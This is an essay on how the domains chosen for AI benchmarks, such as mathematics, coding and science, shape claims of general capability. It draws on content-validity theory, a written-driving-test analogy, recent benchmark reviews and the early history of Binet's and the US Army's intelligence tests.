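# How the choice of benchmark domains shapes what counts as general AI capability

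## How a set of tasks becomes a measure of general capability

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a new model, and journalists and investors repeat them. Legislators have started to rely on them too. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) that under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models carry systemic risk.

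The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove that held a levelling rod steady so that surveyors could measure heights from a known point. Everyone agrees on what height is, but a set of mathematics problems yields only a percentage solved, and somebody has to decide what that percentage measures. Eriksson and colleagues include this decision in their definition of a benchmark, which says that researchers treat the test data and the metric as "representing one or more specific tasks or related capabilities".

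Companies describe their systems as intelligent, or even generally intelligent, based on tasks from a modest number of domains. A domain is the subject area a task belongs to, such as mathematics, programming or law. The claim covers a much larger task universe, meaning all the tasks to which people want to extend the score, most of which nobody ever tests. Analysts often read several tests together as a battery. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, draws on FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard in a single analysis. A battery covers more of the task universe than one test does, but people still choose what goes into it.

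### Two test items

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong secondary-school students, and AI researchers reuse its problems as a benchmark. One problem from 2025 asks for the sum of all whole-number bases *b* greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base *b*, 17 means *b* + 7 and 97 means 9*b* + 7. Since 9*b* + 7 equals 9(*b* + 7) − 56, *b* + 7 must divide 56. Because *b* is greater than 9, *b* + 7 is either 28 or 56, so *b* is 21 or 49, and the answer is 70. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark each response by comparing two numbers.

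SWE-bench, which a Princeton-led group published in 2023, takes its tasks from the repair history of open-source Python software. One task comes from Astropy, an astronomy library. A user had reported that a function for checking whether the parts of a composite model act independently gave wrong results when one composite was nested inside another. The human repair changed one value in one line. The AI system receives the report and the code base and has to fix the fault itself. A program then runs tests that failed before the repair and should now pass, along with older tests that should still pass.

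*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) groups its benchmarks into four domains: mathematics, coding, science, and cybersecurity. Mathematics includes AIME problems, and coding includes SWE-bench.

### From solved items to general capability

If a system solves 28 of the 30 AIME problems from one year, the result describes its performance on those 30 problems. The result also depends on the harness, the software that manages the model's memory and tools during testing, and this effect can be large. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, reports results on a set of game-like environments in which a system has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

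The next claim is that the system can solve AIME-type problems in general. This assumes that the 30 problems are representative of other problems of that type, and that the system was not already familiar with them. OpenAI checked for such familiarity in cybersecurity. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for that model, reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the older flaws before, so it built a second version of the test from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39% on that version, which nobody could have predicted from the first score. The newer flaws may also have been harder, so the drop does not isolate the effect of familiarity.

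The claim that a model "is good at mathematics" covers much more than a contest score. Mathematicians also choose which questions to pursue, invent definitions, find errors in colleagues' arguments and explain things to students. A contest with whole-number answers tests little of this directly, so the claim assumes that a model with the tested skill also has the untested ones. Recent results in mathematics support that assumption fairly well. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers, and OpenAI published new research results alongside the score. One of them shows that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

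In programming, too, the test items cover less than the domain. Most benchmarking so far has dealt with narrowly scoped work such as fixing bugs, solving mathematics problems and writing reports, according to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026). A job involves many such tasks, as well as working out which ones need doing.

Calling a model generally capable because of its benchmark scores assumes that the tested domains can stand in for the untested ones. This could be justified if the tested domains are a fair sample of all tasks, or if one underlying ability drives performance nearly everywhere, in which case almost any reasonable selection would do. Epoch AI, a research group that builds and analyses benchmarks, finds that scores correlate strongly across domains, but it leaves open whether this reflects a common ability or companies working on every domain at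 once. Whichever explanation is right, some results don't fit the pattern. Business Data Solutions' *AI Benchmarks*, a summary of the AI Index 2026, lists a gold medal for a Google model at the International Mathematical Olympiad next to a test of reading analogue clocks, on which the best model was right 50.1% of the time. Those figures are from early in the year and may well have changed since, but they show how inaccurate a prediction from one domain to another could be at the time.

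### The benchmarks behind the general claims

Most earlier benchmarks were named after the task they tested. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces the practice from a US defence agency's 1987 speech-recognition test to ImageNet, the image-classification contest that a neural network won in 2012, setting off the boom in deep learning. A good ImageNet score meant that a program could classify images.

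GLUE (2018) had a wider aim, reflected in its full name, General Language Understanding Evaluation. It consisted of nine tasks on short English texts, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Leading systems overtook its human baseline in about a year. MMLU followed in 2020 with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. For several years, its score was the usual shorthand for a language model's knowledge and reasoning ability. GPQA (2023) contained graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that skilled people from other fields mostly failed, even with a web search. SWE-bench appeared the same year, followed by FrontierMath in 2024 and Humanity's Last Exam in 2025. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from more than a hundred subjects, and about two-fifths of the questions are mathematical.

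The benchmarks were replaced because they had become saturated, meaning that leading systems scored too high for the benchmarks to separate them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark by the standard error of that gap, which gives a ratio *R*. The saturation index is exp(−*R*²), so it approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. Of the 60 text benchmarks examined, 29 scored 0.7 or higher, which the paper classes as high or very high saturation.

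GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, shows how the calculation works. In OpenAI's September table, the best score is 96.0% and the fifth-best is 93.7%, a gap of 2.3 points. The set has 198 questions, but Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of that number in their error formula, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating the comparison. This gives a standard error of about 8.3 points, an *R* of 0.28 and an index of 0.93, which falls in their "very high" band. Even with the full 198 questions in the formula, the gap is too small to count as a real difference.

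GLUE, MMLU and SWE-bench Verified are also saturated. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human programmers had screened, rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year, according to Business Data Solutions. Its successor, SWE-Bench Pro, still separated models when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 earlier in 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports 80.3% for that model and 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Humanity's Last Exam is not saturated. In the results table of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's November model scores 74.2% with tools and GPT-6 Astra scores 57.2%.

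Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which OpenAI calls saturated. A score that high leaves too little room for the test to be useful for measuring whatever comes after Astra, but it still distinguished the other models in the same table, which scored between 73.2% and 87.8%.

Akhtar and colleagues note that saturation can mean systems have mastered the task, if the test was sound to begin with. For generality, the design of the replacement tests matters more. Test writers generally responded to saturation with harder questions, which often meant covering fewer subjects. MMLU had 57 subjects, GPQA three and FrontierMath one. Humanity's Last Exam instead covered a wide range of subjects, though with a heavy tilt towards mathematics. A system that did well on each successive test was certainly improving, but several of the tests covered less of the task universe than the ones before them.

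### The domains in one release table

Developers can choose from many benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues counted 190 different ones in 61 evaluation reports that major companies issued between January 2022 and November 2025. The benchmarks a company picks for a launch therefore indicate something about which abilities it wants to emphasize.

GPT-6 Astra is a good example because the claims about it were so broad. OpenAI introduced it in September 2026 as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, and left users to judge whether Astra met the definition.

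The launch page has 40 rows of results under nine headings. Six rows concern alignment (whether the model stays within its instructions and avoids harm or false statements), and the other 34 concern capability. OpenAI's headings mix subject areas with types of test ("Academic", "Long Context"), so the count below regroups the rows by what the tasks are about.

| Domain | Rows | What they contain |
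|---|---|---|
| Programming and cybersecurity | 11 | Six coding rows; five on attacking, securing or reverse-engineering software |
| Natural science and medicine | 6 | GPQA Diamond, Terminal-Bench Science, genetics, medicinal chemistry, life sciences, health |
| Office, design and data work | 5 | Business workflows, web research, computer-aided design, internal design and data-science tasks |
| Operating a computer | 3 | Agents' Last Exam, OSWorld 2.0, ScreenSpot-Pro |
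| Abstract puzzles | 3 | Three generations of ARC-AGI |
| Retrieval from long texts | 2 | One test at two lengths |
| Mathematics | 1 | FrontierMath Tier 4 |
| Mixed academic exam | 1 | Humanity's Last Exam |
| Music | 1 | Transcribing printed string-quartet scores |
| Composite of other benchmarks | 1 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |

Other people would sort a few rows differently. Terminal-Bench Science, for example, could go under programming. But software is the largest group on any reasonable sorting, with about a third of the rows. Mathematics, which critics of benchmarks usually name first, has only one row of its own. The selection has moved towards work that people do at a computer.

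Large parts of human life have no row in the table, including teaching, looking after children or old people, negotiating, managing staff, governing, farming, building, cooking, driving and repair. Fiction, translation and history appear only if a mixed exam happens to include them. The lack of a legal benchmark is curious, since OpenAI prints a customer's praise for Astra's legal work on the same page.

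Anthropic made a different selection two months later. Its table for Claude Fable 5.2 has 14 benchmarks, of which Anthropic labels two as coding, two as cybersecurity and two as "knowledge work". The other eight cover business workflows, scientific research, protein design, web search, computer use, robotics, chart reading and multidisciplinary reasoning. No benchmark in the table tests only mathematics, and the robotics benchmark uses only simulated robots. Only three benchmarks appear in the same version in both companies' tables.

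A single figure for general capability has to be a weighted average of scores across domains: *G* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …, where each *p* is the score in one domain and each *w* is its weight. A domain without a test gets a weight of zero, even if nobody intended to exclude it.

Even among the domains that companies do test, the weights can decide which model ranks higher. In OpenAI's table, Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath by 97.6% to 87.8% but trails it on Humanity's Last Exam by 57.2% to 65.0%. If only those two benchmarks counted, Astra would rank higher only when FrontierMath carried more than about 44% of the weight. The same table includes the composite index, where Astra scores 61.2, behind three Claude models. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached second place on an updated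 edition of that index, behind Fable 5.2.

These reversals come from existing tests in fields where the companies compete hard. The table has no scores for teaching or repair work to reweight. If developers had built their benchmarks around those domains instead, would the same systems lead, would progress look as fast, and would the same models count as general or dangerous?

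## Content validity: whether a test covers what it claims to measure

Content validity is the degree to which the tasks in a test represent the full set of tasks, or the construct, that the test claims to cover. A construct is the attribute that testers want to measure, such as driving ability, reasoning or general capability. Psychologists and educators have argued about content validity since the 1950s. A table of benchmark results published at a model's launch may be adequate without a row for teaching or repair work, depending on what people conclude from it.

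### A driving test on paper

A licensing office could test applicants with 40 written questions on road signs, right of way, speed limits and stopping distances. Anyone who got at least 36 right would receive a licence without having to drive a car.

The content validity of a test depends on what a pass is claimed to show as well as on the questions. The 40 questions on a written driving test, if well spread, may represent the traffic rules quite well, which is enough if a pass only means that the applicant knows those rules. But if a pass means that the applicant can drive, the questions leave out steering, braking, judging gaps in traffic and noticing a child between two parked cars.

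Face validity concerns only whether a test appears at first sight to represent what it measures (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring what Matters*). For example, a sheet full of road signs looks like a driving test, and many applicants would accept it as one.

Criterion validity concerns outcomes outside the test. The office could follow new drivers for two years and correlate their marks with their accidents to measure what Cronbach and Meehl call predictive validity in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). It could also give everyone a road test on the same day and compare the results to measure concurrent validity. A test can have either kind of validity even if its content seems irrelevant. Careful people might both study the handbook and drive cautiously, in which case the written marks would predict accidents. Cronbach and Meehl mention a block test that may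 predict something an employer cares about, even though the employer has no interest in whether workers can manipulate blocks.

Construct validity concerns whether marks on a written driving test reflect driving ability or something else. An examiner could check whether marks rise with driving experience, and whether they follow road-test results more closely than they follow reading ability. If school-leavers who have just read the handbook regularly beat taxi drivers with twenty years' experience, the test is probably measuring something other than driving ability.

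### Whether good coverage is enough

Test specialists disagree about how much anyone can prove by inspecting a test's questions. Bandalos (2018), in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*, notes that no definition of validity satisfies everyone. She uses the one in the joint standards of three American professional associations, which define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use.

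The simplest account treats a test as a sample. A tester defines the universe of things a driver should be able to do, draws tasks from it systematically, and generalises from those tasks to the rest. Lennon (1956) takes this approach in *Assumptions Underlying the Use of Content Validity*, but treats the applicant's responses, not the printed questions, as the sample. Lennon also argues that the test's validity depends partly on how clearly the tester has defined the universe.

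In the 1970s the psychologists Robert Guion and Samuel Messick objected that content alone cannot validate a score. Fitzpatrick develops their case in *The Meaning of Content Validity* (1983), arguing that validity is about what scores mean, so evidence for it must come from studying scores. Experts can approve every question on a written driving test and still not know why an applicant scored poorly. The applicant may not know the rules, or may read the language slowly. Fitzpatrick found that specialists used "content validity" in six senses and recommended dropping the term. Good sampling of test content would instead be called "content representativeness".

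Specialists kept the term anyway, and much of the sampling view holds despite the objection. Fitzpatrick accepts that questions representing a well-defined domain give some logical grounds for generalising to the rest of it, preferably with data to confirm this. Poor coverage can also be enough to reject a claim about what a test measures before anyone takes it, as when a written test is said to show whether someone can park.

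Cronbach and Meehl were concerned with attributes that no accepted set of tasks or outside criterion fully defines, so sampling tasks cannot establish that a test measures them. They proposed using a nomological network, a set of expected relations between the attribute, other attributes and things people can observe. Driving skill, for example, should increase with practice, decrease with fatigue, be associated with fewer accidents and have little to do with spelling. If test results fit these expectations, that supports interpreting the test as a measure of driving skill.

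Their example from physics is the thermometer. People first judged temperature by touch, and a column of mercury does not look like a measure of hotness. But the mercury's expansion roughly agreed with touch, different observers read it the same way, and it made other regularities clearer, such as the melting points of materials. Physicists eventually trusted the thermometer over touch. Alfred Binet's intelligence scale had a similar history. Psychologists first valued it because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgments, and by 1955 they would trust the test over the teachers when the two disagreed.

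Critics have doubted that psychologists can validate tests using nomological networks. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2004 that such networks fix the meaning of few, if any, psychological terms. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, replies that the problem is the thin networks psychologists have used. It is hard to get the same people to sit dozens of tests, whereas running another benchmark on a language model is easy. This reply is fair for domains that have benchmarks, but it doesn't help with childcare or negotiation until somebody writes tests for them.

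Messick later combined content, criteria and consequences into one broad idea of construct validity, and Michael Kane refined the approach in 2013. On their account, people validate a particular interpretation or use of a score by stating the assumptions behind it and supporting each one. Using the written driving test to issue licences involves three assumptions: that 36 correct answers show knowledge of the rules in general, that this knowledge carries over to behaviour on the road, and that this behaviour justifies a licence. The argument fails at the second assumption, so the licensing office knows where to look for more evidence.

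Borsboom and others complained that this made validity so broad that nobody could say where a tester establishes it. Freiesleben adds that it gives researchers little help in working out what an attribute like reasoning is. Kane largely concedes this, accepting that claims about theoretical attributes usually need a nomological network to support them. The two approaches are easier to combine than their supporters' debate suggests.

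Borsboom's account is the most demanding. A test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. By this standard, the written driving test does not measure driving skill, because someone who has never driven can get full marks. The standard is harder to apply to language models. Freiesleben doubts that anyone can yet say what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than just behave in ways that resemble it. A defender of Borsboom could cite research that traces some behaviours to particular mechanisms inside models, but Freiesleben answers that these are mostly narrow behaviours such as addition, and that the evidence on broader abilities is still fragmentary. A stricter defender could refuse to speak of measuring capabilities in AI at all, but Freiesleben thinks this would give up a useful way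 of describing and predicting what models do.

The causal account implies that a benchmark does not need to cover many domains if one underlying ability drives performance in nearly all of them, a consequence its critics tend to overlook. Similarly, a thermometer does not need to be tested on a representative sample of hot objects, because temperature drives the reading in every case.

### Too little and too much

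Messick distinguished two ways a test can go wrong. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out important parts of what it claims to measure. A driving test taken only on paper is an extreme case. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to what the test claims to measure. The paper driving test has this fault too, because a skilled driver who reads the language poorly will lose marks.

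Some AI benchmarks also leave out part of the skill they claim to measure, or test something outside it. Bean and colleagues give the AIME mathematics contest as an example of the first fault. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problem-setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on these problems would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which language models often got wrong when Bean and colleagues wrote. They also found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required answers in a set format, such as a particular data structure. A model may lose the mark for a correct answer because the format is wrong.

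Widening a test's coverage can make its scores depend more on things it isn't meant to measure, and reducing that dependence can leave gaps in coverage. If a licensing office adds a drive through town to its written test, it covers more of what drivers do, but marks also depend on the applicant's nerves, the traffic that morning and the examiner's strictness. If it replaces the written questions with pictures, reading ability affects marks less, but the test loses rules that are hard to draw. Similarly, when AI developers move from exam questions to long office tasks, they gain coverage, but scores depend more on the harness, the software that runs the model and connects it to tools.

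### Asking a panel of experts

In 1975 C. H. Lawshe, who worked on employment tests, proposed a way to put a number on expert opinion. Each member of a panel says whether an item is essential to the job. Salisbury University's *Calculating CVR* gives the resulting content validity ratio as

CVR = (*n*ₑ − *N*/2) / (*N*/2),

where *N* is the number of panel members who respond and *n*ₑ is the number who call the item essential. With 10 judges, *N*/2 is 5. If 9 of them call a question about right of way essential, the ratio is (9 − 5)/5 = 0.8. If only 5 do, it is (5 − 5)/5 = 0. Two votes would give −0.6. The ratio runs from −1, when nobody considers the item essential, to 1, when everybody does, and test developers use it to find items they should revise or remove.

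A ratio of zero can reflect a reasonable disagreement. Suppose five of the ten examiners work in the mountains and call a question about skidding on ice essential, while the five from the coast do not. The office may drop the question because of its low ratio, even though the question is essential for half the region's drivers. The result depends on who sits on the panel, so a panel of software engineers would probably rate bug-fixing tasks higher than a panel of nurses would.

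The ratio also doesn't account for tasks that nobody proposed. If all ten examiners call all 40 written questions essential, every item has a ratio of 1, the best possible result, even though the test contains no driving. Experts can use the ratings to shorten a list, but to find a missing task, someone has to compare the test with an independent description of the job.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

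Linn (1980), in *Issues of validity for criterion-referenced measures*, argued that the inferences people draw from a test should determine what evidence they need. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) turns this principle into a procedure for AI. An evaluator first writes down the claim and decides whether it concerns a criterion, which people can measure directly, or a construct, which they cannot. The evaluator then checks whether the benchmark measures what the claim is about. The further the claim is from what the benchmark measures, the more evidence it needs.

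Salaudeen and colleagues apply the procedure to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The narrowest claim is that a model can answer such multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To support it, an evaluator mainly has to check that the questions cover those subjects properly and that the result holds in other settings. Experts wrote the questions, which helps, but they may have neglected some subfields, so Salaudeen and colleagues recommend mapping the content systematically.

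The claim that the model can answer scientific questions in general also requires evidence that GPQA scores predict performance on other scientific tests, such as real graduate examinations. The claim that it has general reasoning ability requires further evidence that GPQA scores agree with other measures of reasoning and do not merely reflect specialist knowledge or memorised facts. The paper that introduced GPQA did not provide this evidence.

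Salaudeen and colleagues also consider a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They think it reasonable to infer that the system can also solve textbook problems in linear algebra, but a much bigger leap to infer that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. Even the first inference is weaker than they suggest, because Olympiad problems mostly cover school topics, which exclude much of a first course in linear algebra. The inference therefore relies on the two skills being correlated, not on shared content.

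The procedure is useful because it lets people keep the narrow claim when the broad one fails. A GPQA score can be good evidence of how well a model answers science questions even if it is weak evidence of intelligence. Salaudeen and colleagues quote Cronbach and Meehl on this principle: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

### How AI benchmarks choose their items

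Bean and colleagues carried out the largest check of these practices so far in AI research. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model removed the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read the papers, kept 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, and answered a set of questions about each. Two reviewers independently assessed each of 46 papers and agreed moderately well, with an average kappa of 0.524, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

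Of the benchmarks, 18.5% were designed to test reasoning, 8.1% alignment and 5.7% code generation. These figures count the abilities researchers set out to measure, not domains. "Reasoning" probably includes much of the mathematics, since the reviewers classify the school-mathematics benchmark GSM8K as a test of multi-step mathematical reasoning. The share for code is small compared with OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra, where about a third of the rows concern software. Academic researchers seem to have written benchmarks on a much wider range of subjects than the companies choose to report.

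Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that other researchers define the same thing differently or that it has no clear definition. That leaves about 41% of all the benchmarks (78.2% × 52.2%) with a definition that was both stated and widely agreed. For the rest, readers have no agreed definition against which to check what the test covers.

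The way researchers found their items was no more reassuring:

| Source or selection of items | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Some items from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Some items from human exams and other existing sources | 38.2% |
| All items from another benchmark | 7.7% |
| All items chosen because the data were easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Some random sampling from a defined set of tasks | 17.1% |
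| Only random sampling from a defined set of tasks | 7.0% |

Reuse carries earlier choices of domain into new benchmarks. If someone builds a benchmark from an older one that came from a school exam, its coverage still reflects what the examiners wanted to teach and could mark. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 53.4% of the papers offered some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

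The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some that now appear in launch tables. A benchmark can be sound even if its paper fails to justify it. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they are concerned when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning.

Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, looked for gaps in how benchmarks cover individual skills. They built a tool that searches about 70,000 items from more than 20 sets of benchmarks. A user describes a task in ordinary words, and a language model writes sample questions for it. The tool retrieves the benchmark items closest in meaning to those samples, and a language model removes the obviously irrelevant ones.

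To test coverage, Diddee and colleagues took 20 broad skills and had a language model write six variants of each that differed in one respect, such as the programming language for code generation. They then measured the share of retrieved items that a language model judged fully relevant to each variant. The share was 87% for Python, 74% for C++, 48% for Rust, 35% for JavaScript, 29% for Java and 10% for Go. It varied less for story writing, with 76% for fantasy and 52% for historical fiction.

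A single "coding" score from these benchmarks would therefore mostly measure skill in some languages and barely measure it in others. The weights don't match practical importance either, since far more programmers use JavaScript than Rust. This uneven coverage matters less if skill in Python carries over well to Go. It may, but a tester cannot learn that from the Python items.

The percentages are rough because they describe the items the tool retrieved, not each language's share of the whole collection, and because a language model did the judging. Ten practitioners checked 4,260 judgments from other parts of the study. On the broad skills, they gave the retrieved items an average relevance of 0.80, compared with the model's 0.91, and the practitioners and the model agreed only weakly about which items were more relevant. But a simple word-matching search produced the same pattern of gaps,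 so the retrieval method probably did not create them.

Diddee and colleagues also found that the choice of items can change which model scores best. They compared eight models on items about Hinduism. Some that ranked near the top on multiple-choice questions from one benchmark fell almost to the bottom on text-completion items from another. A buyer who saw only one of the rankings would miss this reversal. Because the two sets of items covered the same topic with different tasks, the reversal is partly due to format.

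### A task universe without a boundary

BenchBrowser can expose the shortage of Go because programming languages can be listed, as can driving manoeuvres and school subjects. *What to Assess? (2025)*, a textbook chapter on test design, advises developers to base the set of possible items on an accepted body of knowledge with a discernible boundary. "General capability" has no such boundary. One researcher might include every task that people do for pay, another everything a person can learn, and a third only work on a computer. Each of these definitions could support a sampling plan, but nobody can check a benchmark against all of them at once, and companies that call a model generally capable rarely say which one they mean.

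If the tested domains make up a share *s* of the task universe and a system succeeds on a share *p* of the tasks in them, its success rate over the whole universe lies between *sp*, if it fails everything else, and *sp* + (1 − *s*), if it succeeds at everything else. For example, if traffic rules are 20% of driving and an applicant knows 95% of them, then without further assumptions the applicant's overall success rate could be anywhere from 19% to 99%. A harder written test would measure *p* more precisely but leave the 80-point gap unchanged. The licensing office can estimate *s* by studying what drivers do, but nobody can estimate it for general capability until people agree on which tasks belong in the universe.

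Messick's distinction also becomes harder to apply. Trouble with an answer format is irrelevant to what a mathematics test measures, but following format instructions is arguably part of general capability, along with reading, patience and tool use. Almost any task is then relevant to a test of general capability, and a test that omits almost any task underrepresents it.

Freiesleben proposes first defining an ability through a nomological network, which specifies the tasks that make up the ability and how it relates to other abilities. Researchers would then write a benchmark for each task and check whether models' scores show the expected relations. The proposal is about reasoning, but the method extends to broader abilities. Freiesleben suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which places narrow tasks at the bottom, broader abilities such as reasoning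 and working memory above them, and general ability at the top.

Suppose a model scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, although the theory expects the two to go together. Either the benchmarks are poor or the theory does not fit the model. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because AI researchers are still learning how to design them. This is sensible while benchmarks are weak, but if the abilities of AI systems really are organised differently from those of people, researchers who follow this rule could spend years rewriting sound benchmarks to fit a theory of human minds. The theory may also omit relevant abilities, because John Carroll based his part of it on a survey of existing factor-analytic studies, which covered only abilities that earlier psychologists had thought to test.

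## How human intelligence tests chose their tasks

The psychologists whose studies Carroll surveyed had often built their tests for institutions. The best-known batteries came out of work for schools, an army and a psychiatric hospital. The decisions each institution had to make about people, and its limited time and staff, restricted which tasks its psychologists could use and so affected what a high score meant.

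### Sorting pupils in Paris

At the start of the twentieth century, European states wanted primary schooling to be free and compulsory for every child, including those who could not follow ordinary lessons. *DeSanctis vs Binet tests* (2022) describes this as the background to the first carefully designed intelligence tests, which Sante De Sanctis in Italy and Alfred Binet in France both presented in 1905. A French government commission had just ruled that no school could move a child to a special class without an examination showing that the child's intelligence was too low to profit from normal teaching. In *The Development of Intelligence in Children*, an English collection of their papers, Binet and Simon (1916) complain that the commission never said how to carry out this examination, so they set out to supply a method.

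The designers of early intelligence tests first had to decide what to test. Francis Galton, who pioneered the study of individual differences in Britain, had believed that intelligence depended on sharp senses (Minton, 1998). In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, Binet (1905) answered that Helen Keller was very intelligent despite being blind and deaf. He thought that judgment mattered most in practical life, so the examiner asked children what they should do before making a very important decision, or had them draw how a folded sheet with a notch cut in it would look when unfolded.

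Practical limits also affected the choice of tasks. Binet found that children tired after twenty minutes, and he wanted to fit in at least ten tasks, which left about two minutes for each. He had learned a lot from giving people five minutes alone to memorise a passage, but he dropped the exercise because it took too long and the child's mind might wander. In a later version of the test, four-year-olds had to name a key, a penknife and a coin. Binet and Simon picked these objects because examiners usually had them in their pockets.

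In 1908 Binet and Simon assigned each task to the age at which most children could do it. They also used age to rank answers. Shown a picture of a man and a boy with a loaded cart, three-year-olds listed what they saw, seven-year-olds described what the people were doing, and older children guessed at a story, such as a family moving out without paying the rent. Binet and Simon ranked the guess above the description because only older children offered one, though they considered the objection that a plain description is sounder.

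Choosing tasks by how well they separate children of different ages lets schooling affect the score. Where school is compulsory, a ten-year-old has usually had one more year of lessons than a nine-year-old, as well as one more year of growth. A task that depends on lessons will separate the two ages about as well as one that depends on mental development, and pass rates by age cannot show which kind of task it is. Binet and Simon strengthened the effect in 1908 by asking head teachers to send only pupils who were at the normal stage in their studies, which made normal school progress part of the standard for each age.

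They also treated agreement with school standing as evidence that the scale worked. Fourteen pupils who were three years behind in their studies all scored between one and five years below their age. In 1911 Binet compared test level with school level in about a hundred pupils not selected for their school record, and found an average gap of 0.7 years. Only one pupil was ahead on one measure and behind on the other. Binet would presumably have questioned the tests if their results had disagreed with school standing more often.

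Binet tried to keep schooling out of his tests. The 1905 tasks required no reading or writing. The 1908 scale included some that did, but in 1911 he removed reading, dictation and copying sentences. At the nine-year level of the revised scale, however, children still had to name the months, recognise nine coins and give change from 20 sous. Binet attributed success on these tasks to home training, practical life and school exercises. Each level had five tasks, each worth a fifth of a year, so a child who had never learned these three skills would score 0.6 years lower.

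The scale could still separate intelligence from schooling in some cases. A twelve-year-old named Dufour had long lived in the country and had attended school for only six months. He was in a class for much younger children, but his score was normal for his age, and he soon began to catch up. Some dependence on schooling was also reasonable for the commission's purpose, which was to find out which children could cope with ordinary lessons.

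Persistence also matters at school, but Binet and Simon could not measure it in a short interview. In an experiment that showed why, 17 pupils crossed out certain letters in a printed text for five minutes at a time. Inattentive children worked fairly steadily while the examiner watched, but usually got much less done when left alone with their classmates. The judgments Binet and Simon made by comparing the two conditions matched the teachers' for 14 of the 17 pupils. They described life as "a combat of characters" more than a contest of intelligence, and they knew that persistence would matter later and that their scale missed it.

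Social class raised a harder problem. Ovide Decroly and Julia Degand gave the tests to 43 pupils at their private school in Brussels. The pupils' parents included doctors, professors and well-known lawyers, and the children were on average a year and a half ahead of the Parisian norms, which came from schools in poorer districts. Binet found that their lead was largest on tasks involving language and smaller on school exercises. The tests could have depended too much on how people spoke at home, or richer children could have been more intelligent. Binet accepted that richer children were more intelligent, without deciding whether the cause was heredity or education. He saw no reason to change the tasks, so the scale continued to favour children from well-spoken homes.

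### Testing recruits by the roomful

When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, its army wanted to assign recruits to suitable roles quickly and find men who could become officers or intelligence specialists, according to Popular Science's *Can you pass the U.S. Army's World War I-era intelligence test?*. Robert Yerkes, the president of the American Psychological Association, persuaded the army to use intelligence tests. Slate (2013) reports that he and his staff had tested 1,726,000 soldiers by the end of the war. Binet's method required an individual interview of about half an hour, so testing that many soldiers with it would have taken about 863,000 hours.

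Seven psychologists met at Vineland, New Jersey, to design a faster examination. *Procedures in employment psychology* lists their criteria. The tests had to measure a wide range of intelligence validly, suit groups, be quick and objective to score, and resist coaching, cheating and malingering (deliberately doing badly). Most of these requirements concerned how to run and mark a test, and they ruled out much of what Binet had done. An examiner testing a full room could not listen to each man interpret a picture, watch him arrange weights by feel, or decide whether an odd answer was foolish or clever.

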